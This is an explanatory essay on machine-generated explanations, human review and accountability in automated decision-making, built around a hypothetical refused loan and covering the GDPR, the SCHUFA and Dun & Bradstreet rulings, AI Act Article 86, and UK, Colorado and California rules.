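# Explanations of AI decisions, human appeal, and the governance of automated decision-making

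## Explanation, human review and accountability: the terms of the question

An automated decision is a decision about a person that a computer system makes, or largely determines, using data about that person. Lenders, employers and welfare agencies use such systems to decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a benefit. The person being decided about, called the decision subject, often sees only the result. Two remedies dominate the debate over what institutions owe decision subjects. One is an explanation of the decision, which is now often machine-generated, meaning that software produces it. The other is human review, in which a person with the authority to change the decision examines it again. Some laws grant both. People disagree about what either remedy achieves for those who are refused and for those responsible for overseeing the systems.

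In *Explanation and justification*, Hadfield traces machine-generated explanations to MYCIN, a program that Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to advise doctors on treating bacterial infections. The researchers doubted that doctors would follow a computer's recommendations without understanding them, so they let doctors ask for the reasons behind them. This was fairly simple because people had written every rule in the program, and it only had to retrieve the relevant ones. A machine-learning model instead derives its rules from thousands or millions of past cases, and much of the research in explainable AI tries to produce explanations of those rules that a person can follow.

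### One refused loan

A hypothetical applicant asks a lender for a loan, and the lender's model scores her 0.46. The pass mark is 0.50, so the lender refuses her and sends two machine-generated explanations with the refusal.

One is a feature attribution, which states how much each input raised or lowered the output. It starts from the average score of 0.55, adds 0.06 for her income, and subtracts 0.09 for her debt and 0.06 for her short time in her job, giving 0.46. The other is a counterfactual explanation, which states what changes to the inputs would have changed the decision. She would have passed with an income of €34,000 instead of €30,000.

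But her file wrongly lists her time in the job as 8 months, when she has worked there for 18. With the right number, the model would give her 0.52 and she would get the loan.

Both explanations can be faithful even though the decision is a mistake. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what produced the decision, which real explanations sometimes fail to do. The model did subtract 0.06 for a short time in the job, but it used a figure of 8 months, and she has been there for 18. If the lender writes only "short time in current job", she may well think that 18 months is short and let it go, whereas she will see the error at once if the letter gives the figure of 8 months.

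### Causes, reasons and justifications

"Why did you refuse me?" can be a request for causes or for reasons. The attribution answers the request for causes by showing that the applicant's debt and her recorded time in the job pushed the score down. Hadfield, a legal scholar, thinks that people in the applicant's position mostly want reasons. She suggests that if a human loan officer were in a brain scanner during the decision, you might truthfully report that a certain brain region was instrumental in the refusal, but this would be "merely a cause" and neither a good nor a bad reason for refusing.

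A reason is a consideration that someone acts on (a motivating reason) or that counts in favour of acting (a normative reason). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates the difference with a finance minister who taxes sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity is a normative reason to introduce it, and may also be the minister's motivating reason. A corrupt minister might introduce it because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. That benefit motivates her but does not count in favour of the tax. In the loan case, the motivating reason belongs to the lender, which chose the model, set the pass mark and declines to lend below it because it expects to lose money on those loans.

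A justification shows that a decision, or the use of a system, was right by some standard. On Hadfield's account, "We decided it wasn't profitable to lend to you" is a valid justification by the rules of the market. Race is an invalid one, and so is the result of a poker game in which staff used loan applications as chips. The refusal of the applicant's loan is harder to judge because the lender had a permitted kind of reason but applied it to a false record. Most philosophers hold that normative reasons are facts, so the false claim that she has been in her job for 8 months can't be one. The lender may have acted reasonably on what it believed, but its own rule, applied to the facts, still favours lending to her.

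Lawyers draw a similar distinction. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) reviews the case law and finds that courts treat the adequacy of the stated reasons and the correctness of the decision as separate issues. American courts also distrust reasons that an agency produces only after making a decision. This matters for explanation software, which often runs after the decision. The software can describe a calculation, but it can't give the lender a reason that nobody there held at the time.

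So far the applicant has asked about one refusal. She could also ask about the whole system, including what data went into it, how often it errs, and why the lender uses a model at all. Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025), in *Two Means to an End Goal*, find both levels in the European Union's ethics guidelines for AI, which call for explanations of the individual decision, the design choices and the rationale for deployment. Explanations of the decision and of the system are easy to confuse, but neither replaces the other. A perfect attribution of her 0.46 score to its inputs would not tell her why the pass mark is 0.50 rather than 0.45, at which she would have got the loan.

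### What an explanation is for

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) divides explanations by purpose into justification, recourse and contestability, which clears up a good deal of confusion.

They reserve "justification" for the use of a model on everyone it will assess. Justifying that use means showing that the model is reliable and fair, and that the institution has the standing to use it. The developer and the lender bear the burden of proof. Experts produce the evidence by testing and auditing, and the public is entitled to assurance that they have done so. Hadfield uses the word more broadly, so that a single refusal also needs justifying. The difference matters because the lender's model could be accurate and fair across all its customers, and its use entirely defensible, even though the decision to refuse this applicant was wrong.

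Recourse is what a person can change to get a better decision next time. Counterfactual explanations are the usual tool for it, such as telling an applicant to earn €4,000 more and apply again. The advice has to concern something she can act on, so "if you were three years younger" is useless. Huang and Grote report the objection that a counterfactual describes what would have to be different but not how to bring it about, and that it treats the inputs as independent when they seldom are. For example, if the applicant gets the extra €4,000 by moving to a better-paid job, her time in the job drops to zero, which may well lower her score.

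Recourse also takes the refusal as correct, whereas contestability is a person's ability to challenge a past decision as mistaken and have it reviewed. Huang and Grote define contestability more narrowly, as providing information that the decision subject can use as a basis for demanding that the lender revoke the decision. They distinguish information sufficient to trigger a review from information sufficient to overturn the result, and they require only the first. A payslip dated 18 months ago would be enough to trigger a review, and rerunning the model on the corrected file, with 0.52 as the outcome, would be enough to overturn the refusal.

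Contesting a decision also changes the person's relationship with the lender. Someone who wants recourse trusts the lender's advice and follows it, while someone who contests is an adversary. The lender may prefer that she never find the error, since the firm could lose trust or money if she did.

"Mistaken" needs a definition here, because every lender refuses some people who would have repaid. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, supply one by comparing the actual decision with two ideals:

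- The normatively correct decision is to lend if she will in fact repay. Nobody can observe this in advance.
- The epistemically correct decision is to lend if her probability of repaying, given her true features, is above the lender's threshold.
- The actual decision is to lend if the model's estimate of that probability, made from the features on file, is above the same threshold.

A decision is normatively contestable if it departs from the first of these standards and epistemically contestable if it departs from the second. The applicant's score can be read as an estimated probability of repayment. It is 0.46 on the file and 0.52 on the true record, so she has an epistemic ground for contesting the decision unless the model itself is off by more than 0.02 in her case. She is only asking the lender to apply its own rule to correct data. She doesn't have to prove that she will repay, which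 she couldn't do, or challenge the threshold, which Freiesleben and colleagues regard as the lender's ethical choice about how much risk of error to accept.

An appeal is the decision subject's request that starts a review. To count as a review, a second look must meet certain requirements. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), requires a person with the authority and competence to change the decision, who considers all the relevant data and does more than make a token gesture. An officer who opens the applicant's record, sees the score of 0.46 and confirms the refusal has not reviewed the decision in this sense.

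*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) lists five ways a challenge can fail, and a missing explanation is only one of them. A person may have an explanation but no means of checking it, as when the lender won't show the applicant the file. She may have the evidence but nowhere to take it. The body that hears her may have no clear standard for deciding. Or she may win and nothing changes, as when a credit bureau admits an error but doesn't correct the record.

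### Who asks, and who answers for it

An explanation of why the applicant was refused has several audiences, who need different things from it. The applicant needs plain words and the values on her file. A reviewer who hears her appeal needs to know where those values came from. A supervisor, who monitors the model across thousands of applications, cares less about her debt than about whether many job records are out of date. A regulator wants to know whether the lender complies with the law. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of empirical studies, similarly reports that affected people want recourse or grounds for a challenge, regulators want to audit, and developers want to debug. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) adds that format matters as much as content, and that people often think they have understood an explanation when they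 have grasped only part of it. Hadfield complains that the field still mostly serves the experts who build or use a system, as MYCIN did, whereas the right to an explanation belongs to the patient or the borrower.

A supervisor oversees a system by watching it in use, with the power to correct or stop it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as deliberate monitoring and intervention to reduce risk, and they judge it by whether harms become rarer and milder. They describe at least three layers. One person may correct single outputs in real time, another may track the system over weeks and have it retrained, and a compliance officer may enforce legal and contractual duties. All of them can act without a complaint, whereas human review on appeal begins with one person's complaint and may go no further than her case, even if the same outdated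 data has caused a hundred other applications to be rejected.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) separates human roles by what would happen without the human. If every loan needs an officer's signature, the officer is a gate, because no decision is made without her. If the model decides by default and a manager can step in, the manager is a switch. Baum and Laux classify the switch role as oversight. A reviewer on appeal fits their scheme imperfectly. Like a switch, she corrects a decision the system made without her, but the refusal has already taken effect when she reviews it, and their category for delayed correction covers only changes to future decisions.

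The standard definition of accountability comes from Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article about European government. An actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens treats the possibility of consequences as essential, though they can be informal and the forum need not impose them itself. Transparency alone is not enough, because publishing information obliges nobody in particular to scrutinise it. Under this definition, the lender has not yet accounted for anything when it sends the applicant an attribution, because she can't question it and the lender faces no consequences if it is inadequate. The actor is the lender, not the model, so a duty to explain in Bovens's sense falls on an organisation and covers conduct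 such as buying the model and failing to check its files.

Governance is the broadest of these terms. It covers the rules, institutions and checks that steer how people build and use AI systems, including oversight and accountability. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) quotes a handbook definition of governance as the process by which "societal activity is organised, coordinated, steered, and managed". *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes it more concretely as setting rules, enforcing them, settling disputes about them and holding those who break them to account.

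### Three questions

An attribution like the applicant's might serve governance by helping a supervisor notice stale records or helping a court hold the lender to its duties, but it might do neither. Some writers hold that accountability requires explanation, and others that the two are separate. Gillis and Simons argue that justification should guide the governance of algorithmic decisions, and that the kind of explanation needed depends on who must justify what to whom.

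Are explainable systems easier to govern? The lender could switch to an interpretable model, such as a short points-based scorecard, that is simple enough for a person to follow its whole calculation. An examiner could then read the rules directly. But a scorecard with the same pass mark might still have refused the applicant, because it would have used the same 8 months.

Does a machine-generated account or a human review better serve a right to an explanation? The applicant received two faithful explanations but did not get the loan. A reviewer who compared her file with her payslips would have found the error, while one who looked only at the score would have missed it. Either reviewer could have closed the case without telling her why the lender had refused her.

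## What the law grants: explanations, human intervention and the right to contest

If the refused loan applicant lives in the European Union, she can ask for both remedies under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018 and governs how organisations use data about people. Article 15 entitles her to information about an automated decision, and Article 22 entitles her to have a person intervene in it.

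### The two rights in the GDPR

Under Article 15(1)(h) she can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" in the decision, along with its significance and expected consequences for her. The lender must provide this because it is the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process her data. It normally has a month to answer. Articles 13 and 14 use the same words for information that the lender must give her without being asked, whether it collects her data from her or gets them from someone else.

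Article 22(1) gives her a right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on her. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), read this as a prohibition in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023, usually called SCHUFA after the company involved), so a lender can breach it even if no customer complains. The prohibition has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on her explicit consent. Under Article 22(3), a lender relying on contract or consent must at least let her obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision, the CJEU requires that law to provide the same minimum.

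Article 22(3) does not specify what the person who intervenes must look at, what standard to apply, or whether to give reasons. Article 15(1)(h) obliges the lender to explain but not to change anything. Article 22 covers only solely automated decisions, and the lender owes the information under Article 15(1)(h) "at least" for those decisions. If an employee took a real part in refusing the applicant, she may well have neither right.

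### Did the GDPR contain a right to explanation?

For years lawyers disagreed about whether Article 15(1)(h) entitled anyone to an explanation of a particular decision. The disagreement began with Recital 71, which lists the same safeguards as Article 22(3) and adds a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". A recital is part of a law's preamble, which courts use to interpret the articles but which creates no rights by itself.

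Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017), in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, argued that lawmakers deliberately left a right to an explanation out of Article 22(3). The European Parliament had wanted it in the binding text, but it ended up in the preamble. Their argument about the remaining provision, Article 15(1)(h), was based on timing. A company can describe how its system works in general before it has decided anything, but it can explain a particular decision only afterwards. Articles 13 and 14 require information about "the logic involved" when the company obtains the data, usually before there is a decision to explain, so the phrase there has to mean the system's general workings. It presumably means the same in Article 15(1)(h), which repeats it word for word. On this reading, the applicant could learn that the lender scores people on income,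 debt and time in the job, but not why she scored 0.46.

Selbst and Powles replied the same year, in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, that the information has to be meaningful to the person who asks for it. It should at least help her use her other rights under the GDPR, including the right to contest, and a general description of credit scoring would hardly do that. They also doubted that the two kinds of explanation can be separated so clearly. If a model always gives the same output for the same inputs, a full account of how it works, together with her inputs, explains why she got her score.

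The repeated wording was the best evidence for the narrow view, but it is weaker than it looks because the applicant can make an Article 15 request after the refusal, when the same words can easily cover the decision. Before the CJEU could reach this question in 2025, it had to settle who must give the explanation when one company calculates the score and another refuses the loan.

### SCHUFA: when a score is already a decision

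SCHUFA is a private German company that sells lenders scores predicting whether people will repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the court papers as OQ after receiving a negative report from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA sent her the score and a broad outline of its methods. It would not disclose which elements went into the score or how much weight each had, because it regarded these as trade secrets. It also said that its clients made the actual decisions.

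OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in October 2018. The commissioner rejected the complaint, and OQ took her case to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. The court asked the CJEU whether producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it.

The Wiesbaden court had noticed that companies could escape the law by buying their scores from someone else. If only the lender makes a decision, SCHUFA doesn't owe OQ an explanation of the logic behind her score. The lender might owe her one but can't provide it, because it doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score.

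In December 2023 the CJEU closed the gap by treating the score as the decision, finding that all three conditions in Article 22(1) were met. The word "decision" is broad enough to include a calculated probability that someone will pay. Scoring is profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics, so it meets the condition about automated processing. The score also affects people significantly, since the Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse the loan in almost all cases when the score is too low. A credit agency in this position therefore needs one of the exceptions in Article 22(2) to produce scores, and it must provide the people it scores with both the information and the human intervention. The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law provided a valid exception, about which that court had already expressed serious doubts.

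The ruling applies only when the lender draws "strongly" on the score. A lender that treats the score as one consideration among several falls outside it, and the closest the judgment comes to a threshold is the phrase "almost all cases". The remedy is also odd. If the agency made the decision, it has to provide the person who reconsiders it, but someone at SCHUFA can only correct the score, not grant the loan. OQ would still have to persuade the lender to look again.

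### Dun & Bradstreet: what the explanation must contain

In the second case, an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, CK, a phone contract worth €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had judged her insufficiently creditworthy in an automated assessment. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency challenged the order in court, claiming trade secrecy, and lost in 2019. It had told CK little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting".

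CK won her case but still did not get the explanation, because the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the judgment, decided that the agency had already done enough, although the agency had supplied nothing new. CK then went to Vienna's administrative court, which appointed an expert to work out what the agency should hand over. The expert listed the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value CK had received on each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list other scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after, so that CK could check whether it was telling the truth. She had reason to doubt the agency, because the information she received showed a very good credit standing, while in the profile the operator relied on, her credit standing was apparently too low for a payment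 of €10 a month.

In its judgment of 27 February 2025, the CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) contains "a genuine right to an explanation", covering both how the mechanism works and the result it produced for the person. So Selbst and Powles were largely right about Article 15. Wachter and colleagues were right that Article 22(3) does not mention an explanation, and the Court used Recital 71 only to support its reading of Article 15.

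According to the CJEU's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the controller must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Providing only the algorithm isn't enough, because it is neither concise nor intelligible. Under the full judgment, a detailed description of every step isn't adequate either, and the complexity of a system is no excuse. The Court wanted an explanation that an ordinary customer could follow, which is quite far from the expert's list of material needed to verify the score.

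The Court also suggested that the Vienna court "could" find it sufficient to tell CK how far different personal data would have led to a different result. People who build explanation software have eagerly taken up this suggestion, which describes a counterfactual explanation without using the term. Wachter and Mittelstadt, who had denied that a right to explanation existed, proposed explanations of this kind with Chris Russell later in 2017. But the Court offered the idea as one way of meeting the standard in a case like CK's, and left the Vienna court to decide whether it was enough.

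The Court held that, where a decision is solely automated, the main purpose of the right to an explanation is to let people express their view and contest the decision under Article 22(3). People who can't understand the reasons for a decision before they challenge it don't get the full protection of those rights. European law thus treats the explanation as a means of contesting the decision, and courts can test whether an explanation is good enough by asking whether it helps a person do that.

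A letter telling the loan applicant that she would have passed with an income of €34,000 might well satisfy the Court's suggestion, but it would leave out the 8 months that caused the refusal. The Court dealt with checking the accuracy of data separately, under the general right of access in the opening words of Article 15(1), which lets her see what the lender holds on her. She should therefore ask for her file as well as the logic behind the decision, because the false entry will be in the file.

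Under the CJEU's ruling, a controller that thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU also held that the GDPR precludes an Austrian rule that normally excluded access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. SCHUFA could therefore no longer refuse OQ's request just by saying that the weights were secret.

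### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right does not apply when a human plays a real part in the decision. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to their risk, goes further in this respect. *Article 86*, as published online by the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, covers decisions that a deployer (an organisation using an AI system) takes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system, and does not require that they be based solely on it. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and she must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

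These high-risk systems are the ones listed in Annex III of the Act, except those for critical infrastructure. The annex covers areas such as hiring, education and public benefits. It also includes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness, as Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes for the leasing industry. Article 86 contains no right to human review or to contest. It is also vague about the explanation, and a business manual for Austria's Ministry of Social Affairs warns companies that the article has no detailed instructions on how to comply.

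Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, takes this to mean that Article 86 matters only to people who can't get an explanation under the GDPR. These will mostly be people subject to decisions that had some human involvement.

It is hard to say whether the right in Article 86 exists yet. In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, published as the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), but did not change Article 86. The *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, shows that the general starting date is still 2 August 2026 and that the requirements for Annex III systems have moved to 2 December 2027. The consolidated dates in Holistic AI's *Article 113* confirm that the delay covers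 only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on paper it has applied since August.

But the applicant probably can't use the Article 86 right to an explanation. Article 6(2), which classifies the Annex III systems as high-risk, is in one of the postponed sections. The amended Article 111(2) is a bigger obstacle because it exempts the operators of high-risk systems that were in service before the new date, unless a system's design changes significantly afterwards. Every lending model in use today falls into that group. A lender that makes no significant change to its model's design could still owe no explanation in 2029, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

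There is an argument for the opposite reading. The recital in the Official Journal of the European Union that justifies the delay cites missing technical standards and national authorities, and a lender needs neither to tell a customer why it refused her. A court could rely on that, but the plain wording favours the lenders, because under one article the whole Act applies to these operators "only if" they redesign their systems.

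### Consumer credit and platform work

For a loan applicant, the most useful new law is the Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225), which applies from 20 November 2026 through the national laws that implement it. Article 18(8) covers any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data, even if a human also takes part. The consumer can request human intervention from the lender, which the directive defines as three rights. She can get a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. She can also express her point of view and have the lender review both the assessment and the loan decision.

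Under the directive, the explanation is part of the human intervention. The applicant makes her request to the company that can grant the loan, which avoids the awkward result in SCHUFA. If the lender refuses her, it must also tell her that it used automated processing and that she can ask for a human assessment. The directive doesn't cover mortgages or business loans.

The EU gives similar rights to people who find work through apps. Under the Platform Work Directive (2024/2831), which member states had to implement by 2 December 2026, a courier or driver can demand an explanation of any decision that an automated system took or supported, and can then ask for a review. The platform has two weeks to reply in writing. Both directives grant these rights to people in a particular kind of relationship, whether or not the decision was fully automated.

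### Britain's new rules and the proposal to rewrite Article 22

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since changed it. Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, in force since 5 February 2026, replace the old Article 22. Companies may now make significant decisions by automated means alone on most of the legal grounds they could use for other processing, and tight restrictions remain mainly for sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. As safeguards, Article 22C requires companies to give people information about such decisions and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

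Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and Article 22D lets the government define this further by regulation. The British text uses the phrase "information about" decisions, which could mean less than an explanation. The UK version of Article 15(1)(h) is still in force, but British courts don't have to follow the Dun & Bradstreet ruling because it came after Brexit.

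In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a smaller change in the same direction. Article 22 currently opens with a right not to be subject to automated decisions. The proposal would replace that opening with a list of conditions under which companies may make such decisions, and would clarify that a company can rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. The rights in Article 22(3) would stay. The proposal is part of a bill on data law, separate from the AI omnibus of July 2026, which didn't change Article 22. If Parliament and the Council agree to it, lenders will find it easier to fully automate refusals, so more refused applicants will meet the "solely automated" condition for an explanation and a review.

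### Colorado and California

The United States has no general federal right to an explanation or human review of automated decisions, though lenders there have long had to give reasons when they refuse credit. Some states have begun to legislate. Colorado passed a broad law on AI decisions in 2024, postponed it, and replaced it in May 2026 before it had taken effect. The replacement, SB 26-189, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers technology that materially influences decisions about matters such as loans, jobs or housing. A company that turns someone down must send them a plain-language account of the decision and the technology's part in it within 30 days. The person can have wrong data corrected and ask for human review, which the company must provide as far as is commercially reasonable. That qualification may weaken the right to review considerably, since human review costs money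 and companies often automate decisions to save that money.

Regulations from California's privacy agency let people opt out of automated decision-making for significant decisions, and ask about the technology's logic and how it produced the output about them. Companies that already use the technology must comply by 1 January 2027. A company can choose not to offer the opt-out if it instead lets people appeal to a human reviewer who has the power to overturn the decision.

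California lists lending as a significant decision, but its privacy law exempts personal data that federal financial privacy law already covers. The exemption often applies to a bank loan applicant's data.

### The clerk who always follows the score

Suppose the lender employs a clerk who opens every application, reads the score and always follows it. Do the applicants still have their rights if a person has signed each refusal?

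If the lender buys its scores, under SCHUFA the score is itself the decision, even if a clerk signs it off. If the lender runs its own model, the answer depends on whether the clerk's role counts as human involvement. Under guidance from the EU's data protection authorities and the Spanish authority's test for a real review, a token role does not count, so the refusals remain solely automated and the applicants keep both rights.

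The case is harder if the clerk reads the files properly and overrides the score one time in twenty. Her involvement is then arguably real, and Article 22 may no longer apply. If so, an applicant whose refusal simply followed the score is no better off, and loses both the explanation and the right to contest. The CJEU's judgment can support either result. The court defined "decision" broadly enough that an in-house score could qualify on its own, but its main concern was that one company held the information while another made the decision, and a lender with its own model does both.

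This gives lenders an incentive to add a little human judgement, which can release them from duties that full automation would impose. The applicant can't easily object, because she can't see how the clerk works. The UK and California rules have the same weakness, since they also depend on how much a human contributed. The Consumer Credit Directive, Article 86 and the Colorado law avoid it by depending only on whether the automated system played some part, or a material one. This seems the better design, because the lender knows whether it used a model, and it is much easier for an authority to check this than to measure how much thought a clerk gave the decision.

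### Who falls between the rights

People in the EU have the weakest legal position when software influences a decision about them but does not make it. If a recruiter reads applications alongside a software ranking and usually, but not always, follows it, a rejected candidate has no clear right under the GDPR to an explanation or a human review. Article 86 of the AI Act will eventually give the candidate a right to an explanation if the software is new or redesigned, but not to a review.

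Others are excluded because of who they are or which system the company used. A self-employed builder who borrows for his business is not a consumer, so he must rely on the GDPR and show that the refusal was solely automated. A limited company has no rights under the GDPR, even if its only employee is its owner. A points-based scorecard whose rules people wrote by hand may not count as an AI system, in which case Article 86 doesn't apply.

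Article 86 also has a gap like the one the CJEU closed in SCHUFA. It covers decisions "taken by the deployer", but when a credit agency runs the system and a bank takes the decision, it is doubtful that either company counts as a deployer that took the decision. If the bank relies strongly on the score, the GDPR closes this gap. If the reliance is only moderate, a consumer can use the credit directive, but the builder may have nobody to ask for an explanation.

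| Law | What triggers it | Explanation | Human review | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Arts 15(1)(h) and 22 | Solely automated decision with significant effects, including a score that a lender strongly relies on | Procedure and principles actually applied, in plain form | Human intervention, own view, contest | May 2018 |
| AI Act, Art 86 | Decision based on the output of a high-risk system | System's role and main elements of the decision | None | August 2026 on paper; probably December 2027 in practice, with older systems exempt |
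| Consumer Credit Directive, Art 18(8) | Credit assessment involving automated processing | Logic, risks and effect on the decision | Own view, review of assessment and decision | 20 November 2026 |
| UK GDPR, Arts 22A–22D | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision | Human intervention, representations, contest | 5 February 2026 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Technology that materially influences an adverse decision | Account of the decision and the technology's role | Yes, if commercially reasonable | 1 January 2027 |
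| California privacy regulations | Technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | Logic and output, on request | Appeal as one alternative to an opt-out | 1 January 2027 for existing uses |

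## Whether accountability requires an explanation

A builder who has no legal right to an explanation might still hold the bank to account in some other way, unless accountability is impossible without an explanation. The argument that it is impossible has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To be accountable is to answer for one's conduct to a forum that can judge it.
2. Answering for a decision means giving the reasons for it.
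3. The reasons for an automated decision lie in the model that produced it.
4. So nobody is accountable for an automated decision without an explanation of the model.

An explanation of the model is any account of how the model turned inputs into outputs, such as the feature attribution that the loan applicant received. If the argument is sound, a lender with an opaque model can't be accountable for its refusals, whatever else it discloses.

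### Two meanings of "reasons"

Premise 1 is Bovens's definition of accountability, under which the forum can also ask questions and the actor may face consequences. Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, contrasts it with a tradition in political philosophy that treats power as legitimate if every reasonable citizen could accept its justification. Bovens's definition is less demanding, because a government can give reasons that half the country rejects and still be accountable, as long as people can dispute those reasons and punish the government for them.

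Premise 2 seems obvious to many lawyers. *The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) argues that a right to explanation appeals to regulators because giving reasons is important in law. It also argues that there is a persistent gap between what a meaningful right would require and what machine learning can deliver.

The premise is plausible if "reasons" means justifying reasons. A court that asks why a lender refused someone wants grounds it can test against a rule. As Pamuk points out, the model can't supply the standard that a justification appeals to. But premise 3 is plausible only if "reasons" means causes, because explanation software finds causes in a model, for example that debt lowered a score by 0.09. The argument uses "reasons" in two different senses, so its conclusion doesn't follow.

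A lender sometimes can't justify a refusal without knowing what caused it, but knowing the cause may not help much. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, imagines learning that a mortgage application failed for lack of a long-term loan history. Loan history might count because it indicates responsible borrowing, or only because it correlates with wealth, which would be less fair and could entrench inequality. Taylor concludes that the applicant sometimes needs to know why a factor counts as well as that it counts. A more detailed attribution of the decision to individual factors wouldn't tell her why they count. The lender could learn a good deal about this by testing whether loan history still predicts repayment among past borrowers of similar wealth, which doesn't require an explanation of the model.

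### What the institution has to answer for

The main objection to premise 3 is that organisations, not models, answer to forums, and they answer for how they choose a model, test it and act on its output. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey et al., 2017) points out that deploying a system nobody can interpret is itself a design decision. A lender that says it can't tell what its model did must therefore also answer for deploying that model.

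Pamuk's example is "Catch and Revoke", a policy the US State Department announced in March 2025. An AI tool reviews foreign students' social media accounts for signs of support for terrorist groups, and the department revokes the visas of students the tool flags. The press reported 1,400 revocations in the first month and a half. The department could disclose which phrases the tool weighs heavily, and a student might use the list to show that the tool had wrongly flagged a post. But the public would not learn from the list why the government revokes visas over posts at all, or how many mistaken revocations it is willing to accept.

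Pamuk separates five things that officials could justify: the decision in one case, the decision rule, the choice of what the system optimises, how well its developers trained it to do that, and its effects on society. Explanation software helps only with the individual decision and the rule. Pamuk wants officials to concentrate on the other three, because these involve choices they made that citizens can judge without understanding the model.

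Officials could lie about these choices, so the forum needs evidence. Kroll and colleagues argue that disclosing the source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient. Even experts struggle to predict what a program will do from reading its code. With machine learning, the code shows how the system learns but not the rule it learned from the data. Disclosure also doesn't show people whether the published rule was the one used to decide their own case.

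Their alternative is to build systems that can prove what they did. The property they want is procedural regularity, which means that the institution announced a set of rules in advance and applied them consistently in every case. For a lender it could work like this:

- Before taking applications, the lender publishes a cryptographic commitment to its model. This is a short string of characters, calculated from the model, that reveals nothing about it but would not match any other model.
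- With each decision, the lender issues a zero-knowledge proof. Anyone can check from this proof that the committed model produced that result from the applicant's data, without seeing the model.
- If a dispute arises, a court or regulator can make the lender open the commitment and can examine the model in private.

The lender could then show, without publishing its trade secrets, that it hadn't quietly used a harsher model on some applicants. Kroll and colleagues apply the approach to the lottery the US government uses to allocate some visas, where losing entrants can't otherwise tell whether the draw was fair.

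They acknowledge that procedural regularity doesn't make a rule good or well reasoned. Procedural regularity wouldn't have helped the loan applicant either. The lender could have issued a valid proof that its model, applied to her file, gave 0.46, and the file would still have listed 8 months instead of 18. In her case, the lender has to account for where the 8 came from and why nobody checked it, and the model contains neither answer.

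Premise 3 is right about some disputes, though. Suppose the applicant moved between two branches of the same company, and the model treated the move as a new job. She agrees that her file is correct but objects to how the model treated the move. The lender's error rates and test reports would not address her complaint. Somebody has to find out how the model handled the transfer, if only by changing that entry and running the model again, and the result would be a small explanation of the model.

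A duty to explain can also help accountability indirectly. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) describes the GDPR's information duties as a defence against "incentivized ignorance", in which a firm is better off not knowing how its system works. A firm that may have to explain its decisions has to keep records, and a court or regulator can use those records even if the explanation doesn't help the customer.

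### Vredenburgh's right to explanation

The most influential philosophical defence of a right to explanation doesn't depend on premise 3. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, follows the philosopher T. M. Scanlon in treating rights as limits on decision-makers' discretion. On this view, a proposed right must protect a weighty and widespread interest that is under threat, protect it better than the alternatives would, and impose a burden that is tolerable to everyone.

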